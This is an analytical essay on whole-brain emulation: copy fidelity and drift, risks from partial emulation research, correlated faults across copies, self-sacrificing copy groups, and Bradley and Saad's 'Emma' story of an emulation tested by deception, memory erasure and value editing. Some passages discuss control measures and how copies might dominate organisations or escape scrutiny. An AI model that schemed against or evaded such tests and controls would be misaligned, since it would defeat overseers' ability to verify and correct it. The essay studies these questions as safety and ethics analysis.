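In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) argues that a copy could become a different person even if the scan and model were perfect. He accepts that a computer could host a mind, but bases his argument on the brain's random fluctuations. Some research describes these as 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones.

Shores follows the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot in calling this noise "wild", meaning that extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve predicts, and a small disturbance can have effects at unpredictable times long afterwards. Two minds that start out identical could therefore diverge a great deal. He compares this to copying a slot machine. If the copy always gives the same results as the original, anyone with the copy can predict the original, which is no longer a proper game of chance. A copy that gives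 its own unpredictable results is more faithful in one sense, but its results no longer match the original's.

Shores is right that a copy wouldn't keep making the same decisions as its original, and Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard already allows for this. It is less clear that the copy would become someone else. The original's brain is just as noisy, and most people keep a recognisable character through decades of that noise. If the copy's noise has the same pattern, the copy should lead a different life with much the same temperament.

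The noise also needn't be as wild as the argument implies. Mandelbrot's wildest kind of randomness has infinite variance, but a neuron's firing rate has an upper limit, so the variance of its activity is finite. 1/f noise needn't contain extreme events either, because the term describes how fluctuations are spread across timescales, not how large the rarest ones are. Programmers can generate it easily. Shores's point is more troubling if a developer adds simple bell-curve noise for convenience, which could give the copy a different temperament from the start.

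### Why drift is hard to detect

The copy may not know that it has changed. People with dementia are often unaware of their illness, which is one reason Strohminger and Nichols asked relatives instead of patients. To compare itself with its former self, a copy would also need accurate memories of who it was. If the scan has altered those memories along with its character, the copy may notice no difference.

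After a destructive scan, the original can't answer any more questions, so developers would have to compare the copy's test results with those the original left behind. Personality tests aren't very precise. Many are scaled so that the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Suppose one has a reliability of 0.85, which is good for a questionnaire. Each score has a standard error of 10 × √(1 − 0.85), or about 3.9 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5.5, so the copy's score would have to differ from the original's by almost 11 points before testers could be 95% confident of a change. If the original had an average score and the copy scored 10 points higher, above 84% of the population, testers still couldn't be that confident.

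Testing the original and the copy four times each would halve that threshold if the errors were independent. The original would need to take the tests on different days, because a bad night's sleep affects every answer given the next morning.

Relatives might notice changes that a questionnaire misses. They could talk to the copy without seeing its body and compare what it says with what they remember. But they would be grieving, and some would badly want the copy to be the person they lost. A better test would mix in conversations with deliberately altered models, so that relatives who accepted every copy would be wrong about some. Building those models, though, might create people with damaged minds.

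Developers could narrow down the cause of drift by keeping the first working file. If a fresh copy from that file differs from records of the original person, the scan or model is probably at fault. If the fresh copy is fine but an older one isn't, the older copy's life or later alterations have changed it. Drift caused by selection is harder to detect this way because each copy may be stable. Developers would need to compare the current workforce with an unselected sample from the first file, including versions that earlier managers had rejected.

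### People who stay themselves

One might reply that minds are tougher than this suggests. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of those children go on to walk, talk and attend school. Adults lose memories, take strong medication and survive strokes, and their families still recognise them. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* quotes Strohminger as saying that someone can "change quite a bit and still seem like basically the same person".

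This is a strong argument against the idea that any small error would make the copy a different person. The table of 20 traits is misleading here because it counts a slight loss of patience as a failure. The ALS patients in Strohminger and Nichols's study averaged 4.22 out of 5 for still being the same person, despite a devastating disease.

Strohminger is less reassuring about the errors that matter most, saying that damage to someone's moral faculties can make them unrecognisable. Living brains also recover partly by changing their connections, which a copy built to the minimal definition of an emulation might not be able to do. Even a recognisable person may not be trustworthy. Families gave patients with frontotemporal dementia an average of 2.99 out of 5, which suggests that they still saw quite a lot of the old person, but few would have let the patient manage their savings.

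### The checks that take time

A hurried developer would probably shorten the testing before the scan, especially if the volunteer was dying. Four sessions over several months would cost little, but the volunteer might not live that long. Interviews with relatives would also be easy to drop, because relatives might raise doubts about a copy that was already good at its job.

Developers in a race would cut long trial runs the most while computers were slow, because checking that a copy stays sane for a year at natural speed takes a year. A hurried developer might instead run twelve copies for a month each. That would catch faults that appear in the first month but miss any that take longer to develop, however many copies the developer ran.

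At a thousand times human speed, a trial of ten subjective years takes less than four days. Competition would then be a poor excuse for skipping the trial, but the copy would have to live through all ten years. If the developer saved money by giving it no company, the isolation could cause the breakdown the trial was meant to detect.

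## Deploying partial and altered copies

A model of a brain can be useful long before it is complete. Good software versions of the circuits that recognise faces could run a security camera, and understanding how neurons learn could improve programs that are otherwise unlike a brain. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expects cruder methods to produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before anyone can copy a person faithfully. Even before that, he expects the research to contribute to neuromorphic AI, which borrows features of the brain without copying any particular one.

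### Parts before the whole

This order of events supports an argument that emulation research is dangerous even if finished emulations would be safe:

1. An emulation needs accurate models of the wiring, the types of neuron, the chemicals that adjust them and the rules by which connections change. Some of these are much harder to get than others, so researchers will solve them years apart.
2. Some of the early solutions will be valuable on their own. People can learn a new word from one or two examples, and an AI company would pay a lot to know how.
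3. AI companies will hear about the solutions, because scientists publish, change jobs and talk. Even the news that something can be done helps a rival to do it.
4. The resulting AI would have a human ability without human motives. Sympathy and guilt depend on other parts of the brain, which companies have less reason to copy.

If this is right, a project that stalls nine-tenths of the way through does more harm than one that fails at the start, because it gives AI developers powerful new methods without producing any emulated people who might help keep the new AI under control.

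When researchers can't measure one of a brain model's parameters, they can use machine learning to adjust it until the model performs well. Because they can easily score how useful the model is but have no score for how human it is, each gap filled this way may make the model more capable and less like a person. A copy might behave just like its original for half a minute, then gradually diverge as a learning rule that researchers invented, rather than measured, changes its connections.

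A project could try to keep its partial results secret, but it would have to do so for many years and with a very large staff. It could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, to avoid discovering anything AI companies could use. That would work only if scans recorded everything that matters, and they don't, so modellers have to learn how neurons behave. Another problem is that a machine able to copy a whole brain can also copy part of one.

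A better reply is that most of the parts would be useless alone. A patch of cortex with nothing connected to it does nothing useful. A whole-brain model that can't change its connections couldn't form lasting memories, and AI developers already have programs that write fluently without forming such memories. Neuroscience has also contributed little to recent progress in AI. But nobody has yet had a working model of how a mammal's brain learns, so this record is weak evidence about what such a model would contribute.

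The risk therefore depends on which parts researchers work out first. A wiring diagram might reveal more about the brain's drives and rewards than about its learning rules, and that could help people who want to give AI humane motives. Learning rules look much riskier to publish. The minimal definition of an emulation leaves them out, so a programme built to that standard could avoid the most dangerous discovery, but its copy couldn't learn its job.

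Other AI may also arrive first, and then partial copies would add little. Bradley and Saad cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Schons doesn't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s, and each copy would need a large data centre to run. If cheaper AI can already do most jobs by then, emulating accountants will bring in little money. This is a strong reply, and it also weakens the commercial reason to race. It wouldn't apply if governments had banned more advanced AI but left emulation legal.

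The person who was scanned could lose out even if the parts are harmless. They agreed to die for a chance of waking up. A company that can sell a model of their visual system may never run the rest, and will have no reason to unless the contract requires it.

### The same fault in every copy

Suppose a bank requires two employees to approve each large transfer, and one person in a hundred would believe a particular swindler's story. If the two employees are different people, the chance that both believe it is 1 in 10,000. If they are copies of one woman, the chance is 1 in 100, because both copies would be fooled or neither would. Requiring a third copy's signature wouldn't help. The swindler could also rob every other bank that employs copies of her, and if he stole a copy, he could practise on it first.

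An employee who makes a particular mistake once in every 1,000 hours of work makes it about twice a year. A million copies of that employee would together make it 1,000 times an hour at natural speed, and about 280 times a second at a thousand times human speed. Some faults would stay hidden until a rare event, such as a war or a financial crash, and then affect every copy on the same day.

Faithful copies of a sound person could have this problem too, since everyone has some weaknesses. A poor scan adds faults that nobody would have found by interviewing the original.

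Copying has one safety advantage, because a company needs to find a fault only once. It can then withdraw every copy it controls and repair the original file, whereas a bank can't quickly retrain a million gullible people. But restarting the copies from that file would erase everything they had learned since, and repairing each copy separately would mean altering a million minds. Someone also has to notice the fault, and the other copies may be the least likely to do so.

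If each copy needs its own data centre, a company could run only a few at first, and it could compare them with human colleagues doing the same work. The danger grows as computing gets cheaper, because the company could run many more copies and may still be relying on a test it did years earlier, when it had only a handful.

### Groups that give up their members

Shulman describes a way of using emulations that involves routinely deleting copies. A company saves an emulation when it is rested and alert. For each short job, it starts a fresh copy from that file, then deletes the copy and reuses the hardware for the next job. The copies don't get tired, bored or distracted. Shulman thinks this might increase output several times over for jobs that take less than an hour.

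A copy that wanted to go on living would resist deletion. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some people might accept deletion because they see it as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts dying for her country, but with the knowledge that another copy will continue their life.

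Even someone who cares only about her own future could found such a group. Suppose she expects to be copied into two people, B and C, and cares equally about both. Her wishes are best served if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself, so she has a reason to train them to.

In Shulman's account, competition leads companies to keep making copies until an emulation's wage barely covers the cost of its hardware. At that point even a modest advantage lets one family of copies outbid the others for computers, and copies that insist on living longer can't pay for their hardware.

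A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies from one saved file and replace each copy before its loyalties changed. It might assign an official to watch each remaining resident. Shulman points out that such a government could protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny. It could also fight wars that no ordinary country would risk. He imagines a first strike in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population. Growing back from a tenth takes about 3.3 doublings, so a population that doubled every three weeks would recover in about ten weeks.

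Hanson doubts this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to the paper. He observes that shared values tend to weaken as groups get larger: a brain is more united than a family, and a firm is more united than a nation. Copies that learn different jobs will grow apart, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps restarting from a single file would therefore stay united but innovate less. He also thinks contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

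Hanson's objections are persuasive against a single group taking over the world, but they are less reassuring about deletion. Shulman describes copies that accept deletion willingly. In Hanson's scenario, a copy may think differently about the contract its original signed for it once its money runs out, and a court might then have to enforce the deletion.

Shulman's account assumes less about fidelity than it first appears to. The copies have to be good enough to do skilled work, but he sets aside whether they have mental states. They have to match one another, which copying a file guarantees, but they don't have to match the original. A copy that works for an hour needs to stay sane for only that hour. A model that can't form lasting memories would make a very poor colleague but might do quite well at short jobs before deletion. So the unfaithful copies that a hurried developer would have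 to sell could suit this kind of work.

The more ambitious parts of the account do need better copies. The copies must be able to learn if they are to be trained for new jobs, and their owner must know what they value to trust them as an army. Shulman proposes testing the saved file exhaustively. That would be easier than testing a million different soldiers, but every copy in the army would share any flaw the tests missed.

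### Safe because they are human?

Supporters of emulation often say we would at least know what we were dealing with. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AI. People have studied one another for thousands of years. A faithful copy would want friends, fear death, understand a promise and be ashamed of breaking it. One copy of a decent person, run at normal speed, is surely safer than an equally capable machine with unknown goals.

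This claim is weaker when applied to what companies would deploy. Salamon herself warns that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast." The career advice organization 80,000 Hours adds that human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment, and that humans can already be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel.

Ordinary people are also fairly safe because they are limited. Someone who wants to dominate others has to sleep, grow old and persuade other people to help. An emulation could run around the clock, live for as long as somebody paid for the hardware, and fill an organisation with copies of itself. Some of history's worst dictators had normal brains, so even if we knew that a copy was human and could be kind, we would still have to decide how much power to give it.

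*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, concludes that emulation probably makes the first arrival of machine intelligence less risky. But somebody would presumably go on to build more powerful AI afterwards, and it is unclear whether two such transitions are safer than one. Encouraging emulation looks better to someone who doubts that unaided humans can control advanced AI, and worse to someone who worries about neuromorphic AI. The known-quantity argument helps with the first transition, provided the copies are faithful and haven't been altered much.

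### Emma

Bradley and Saad imagine what might happen to an emulation that was both unfaithful and altered. In their story, AI systems cause disasters in the late 2030s, including cyberattacks, drone wars and mass unemployment. Governments then ban any AI more advanced than the best system of 2030. By 2080, emulation has become the most promising way to build a more general intelligence, and it is legal because it stays below the benchmarks in the ban.

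A non-profit called OpenMind has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. Its first human emulation, Emma, combines scans of thousands of capable and enthusiastic volunteers. The engineers set many of her parameters to the average across those brains, and at first she barely thinks. Prinz's work on lobster circuits suggests a possible reason. Very different settings can produce the same healthy rhythm, but the average of two working sets may not work.

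The engineers adjust Emma by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis and plausibly has sensations and emotions. She needs another million years or so of activity to think coherently. By then she is capable enough for the law to require safety testing.

OpenMind places her in staged situations, which she often believes are real, to find out what she would do if her interests conflicted with humanity's. When she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, change her settings and test her again. They erase her memory regularly even when she behaves well, so that she can't form long-term plans. They also edit her goals, partly by making her feel anxious or afraid when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. She ends up holding her new values sincerely. As a further precaution, the engineers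 give her a strong aversion to reflecting on them.

The company wants her to be productive as well as safe. It rolls her back to an earlier state instead of letting her sleep, and finds that she does office work best when she thinks she has just come back from a nice holiday. After about 10 million subjective years of this, which take just under two calendar years, customers can use her under supervision. Copies of her then go through about 10 billion more subjective years of testing, much of it in groups, before full release. There is a huge backlog of orders, and OpenMind prepares special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

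Ten million years in two calendar years is equivalent to 5,000 copies running at a thousand times human speed. Ten billion years is about 125 million lifetimes of 80 years. On Schons's estimates, no early emulation programme would have enough computing power for this. Bradley and Saad say that Emma isn't meant as a prediction, and that many real emulations might be deleted too early to suffer everything she does. But one of the less familiar parts of the story is quite realistic, since Schons also expects the first human emulations to pool data from many people.

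Pooling makes Emma's position worse. She has no original whose records would show what she ought to be like, and no relatives who would notice if she changed. None of the thousands of people who consented to a scan can say what she would have wanted.

### Ten ways to wrong her

Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that OpenMind plausibly commits.

| Wrong | What OpenMind does |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes Emma for its own purposes, knowing how it will treat her |
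| Destruction | Deletes many versions of her |
| Suffering | Puts her through confusion, fear and grief |
| Deception | Makes her believe that staged events are real |
| Brainwashing | Removes beliefs and goals it doesn't want her to have |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts and behaviour without asking |
| Exploitation | Sells her work without fair pay or free agreement |
| Confinement | Keeps her in sealed virtual environments |
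| Stunting | Holds back abilities that might become dangerous |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, no property and no say in the rules |

They add that OpenMind would have to show that it hadn't missed anything, including harms that humans can't undergo or even imagine. Nobody can rule out harms that no one has imagined, so this requirement is a better reason for going slowly than for never starting.

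Some of the ten are harder to avoid than others. Imprisoning an innocent person for life is wrong, but most people accept quarantining an innocent traveller with a dangerous infection for a few weeks. A short confinement with decent company might be acceptable for similar reasons. But OpenMind has a weaker excuse than a quarantine officer, because it created the danger it is guarding against. Bradley and Saad make the same point about deleting her in supposed self-defence.

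A test of how Emma behaves when she thinks nobody is watching works only if she doesn't know it is a test. People can agree in advance to this kind of deception. Shop workers know that some customers are inspectors, and volunteers in psychology experiments may agree that the researchers won't tell them everything. A person about to be scanned could agree to occasional staged tests, and a faithful copy would remember agreeing and could withdraw. Emma can't give this advance consent, because no earlier version of her existed to ask.

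The strongest objection to editing Emma's values is that it would be brainwashing. OpenMind could ask for her permission, but to be sure she would agree, it would have to edit her first. Bradley and Saad call this a start-up problem, because nobody can consent to the process that produces their consent. Her approval afterwards is no evidence that the process was acceptable.

Parents also shape their children's values without permission, but they can't delete a thought, and children meet other people, argue and often reject what they were taught. A reasonable test of whether a company has educated a copy or brainwashed it is whether the copy can examine its values and change them. Emma fails this test because her engineers have made her afraid to reflect.

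Some philosophers think it could be permissible to create willing servants. Bradley and Saad discuss philosopher Steve Petersen's imagined machine that makes people who want above all to serve. They also describe Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft from another thought experiment, which is delighted to dive into the sun and send back data. They doubt that these cases are innocent, and argue that Emma's case is different anyway, because nobody can give her the right values at the start and so she must first go through millions of years of reshaping.

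A company that could copy individuals faithfully could find a volunteer who already had good values and enjoyed the work, then leave the copy's values alone. This would remove most of the need for brainwashing, though the copy might still change its mind and would still deserve pay and a vote. Much of what OpenMind does to Emma follows from starting with a mind that never worked properly, so skipping fidelity early on creates both the danger and the mistreatment later.

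Bradley and Saad think the argument holds even for people who doubt that Emma matters. They consider it unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests comparable to a human's below 1%. At 1%, her 10 billion years of testing amount to 100 million years in expectation. Multiplying huge numbers by small probabilities sometimes leads to strange conclusions, but a 1% risk can be unacceptable without any such calculation, as it would be for an airline with a 1% chance of killing its passengers.

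### Less testing could be worse for everyone

Emma's treatment is so bad partly because OpenMind is careful. A company that tested her for a week and then released her would do her far less harm before the launch, but it would expose everyone else to a powerful mind that nobody understood.

A calculation shows why so much testing might be needed. Suppose a copy causes serious incidents at an average rate of *r* per subjective year. The chance of seeing none in *n* years of testing is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* years without an incident, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. The table applies this to a million copies that each work for one subjective year.

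| Testing without an incident | Upper limit on incidents to expect from a million copies |
|---|---|
| 300 years | 10,000 |
| 30,000 years | 100 |
| 3 million years | 1 |
| 10 million years | 0.3 |
| 10 billion years | 0.0003 |

Emma's 10 million years no longer look absurd. If one incident could be a catastrophe, even 0.3 is uncomfortably high. The figures are also valid only if the tests resemble real work and the copy can't tell them apart, which is why OpenMind relies on deception.

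The company could also reduce the conflict by starting with a small release, because the amount of testing needed depends on how much work it plans to sell. It needs roughly three test years for each working year if it wants to expect no more than one incident. Releasing 100 copies for a year would therefore require 300 years of testing instead of 3 million. The company could then count the copies' incident-free work towards the testing needed for a slightly larger release. The copies would spend that time doing real jobs among people who knew what they were, which would be much better for them than more staged betrayals.

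Most of the test years needn't be unpleasant either. Developers could learn a lot from watching a copy work and enjoy its evenings on ordinary days. They would still need some stressful tests, because someone who is honest when calm may not be honest when frightened. But a team that could read the copy's neural activity well might need fewer stressful tests.

Developers can also limit what a copy is able to do, so that less depends on its character. Bradley and Saad count some limits as wrongs, and making a copy less intelligent to keep it harmless is probably one of them. But it isn't wrong to require a human signature before an emulated accountant can move a bank's money, since human employees accept such rules all the time.

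Cutting the tests may not even reduce the copies' suffering. If the engineers haven't noticed that Emma is prone to despair, a million released copies will be prone to it too, and many will belong to customers who don't care about their welfare. Bradley and Saad count this foreseeable suffering against OpenMind as well. A short test followed by mass release could easily cause more suffering than a long test that stopped the release.

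### Delay, and what a race does to it

Bradley and Saad conclude that nobody should develop such systems until these problems are solved. They raise the possibility of a global moratorium on both emulations and conventional AI more advanced than today's best systems, but concede that a moratorium may be unrealistic and that the chance to impose one may soon pass.

Their story shows why it is important to cover both technologies. In it, governments use capability benchmarks to ban advanced AI, and a little over forty years later the ban gives OpenMind a reason to build minds that are much more likely to suffer. A ban on emulation alone could similarly push money into neuromorphic AI, which could build on whatever partial results researchers had already published.

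If a moratorium fails, Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest four smaller measures:

- Governments could prohibit designs that show signs of consciousness, have dangerous abilities, or combine the two.
- They could fund research on which systems have interests and which need safety training.
- They could tax mistreatment.
- They could give legal protection to systems that may have interests.

The tax might multiply two scores, one for how strongly a system shows signs of having interests and one for how badly its owner treats it. A system that scored 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second would pay 45% of the full rate. A company could lower its tax by treating a faithful copy well, but also by removing the signs of interests, whether or not the copy stopped suffering. Legal protection seems safer for emulations because it could start from the fact that a copy came from a human brain, which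 an owner can't change by editing the copy.

A race would put pressure on all of these measures, especially testing. Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies at a thousand times human speed. Completing 3 million subjective years of tests would take three calendar years. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the company can complete only 500,000 subjective years before losing its lead. The upper limit for a million copies then rises from one incident to six. The company might accept six, especially since it is only an upper limit, and its rival could make the same calculation with even less time.

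The race also gives companies little reason to keep a first release small. A company that sells 100 copies this year leaves the rest of the market to any competitor willing to sell a million. A legal cap on copies that applied to every company would remove the temptation to sell more. Inspectors could partly enforce the cap by monitoring large data centres, but enforcement would get harder as each copy needed less hardware.

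Shulman suggests that rival states could police an agreement with joint teams of copies, drawn from each side and regularly reset to a saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. This might solve the problem of trust between governments. But the inspectors' memories would be erased repeatedly for the safety of others, much as Emma's were, so this would be a strange way to enforce a treaty on the welfare of copies.

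Delay is easiest before anyone has a product to lose. Bradley and Saad note that because useful emulations aren't imminent, people have no incentive yet to discount the interests of copies. No company earns money from a human emulation, and no army depends on one. Nobody would lose anything today under a rule that limited the first release to 100 copies, but a company with a million orders for Emma would fight it in court.
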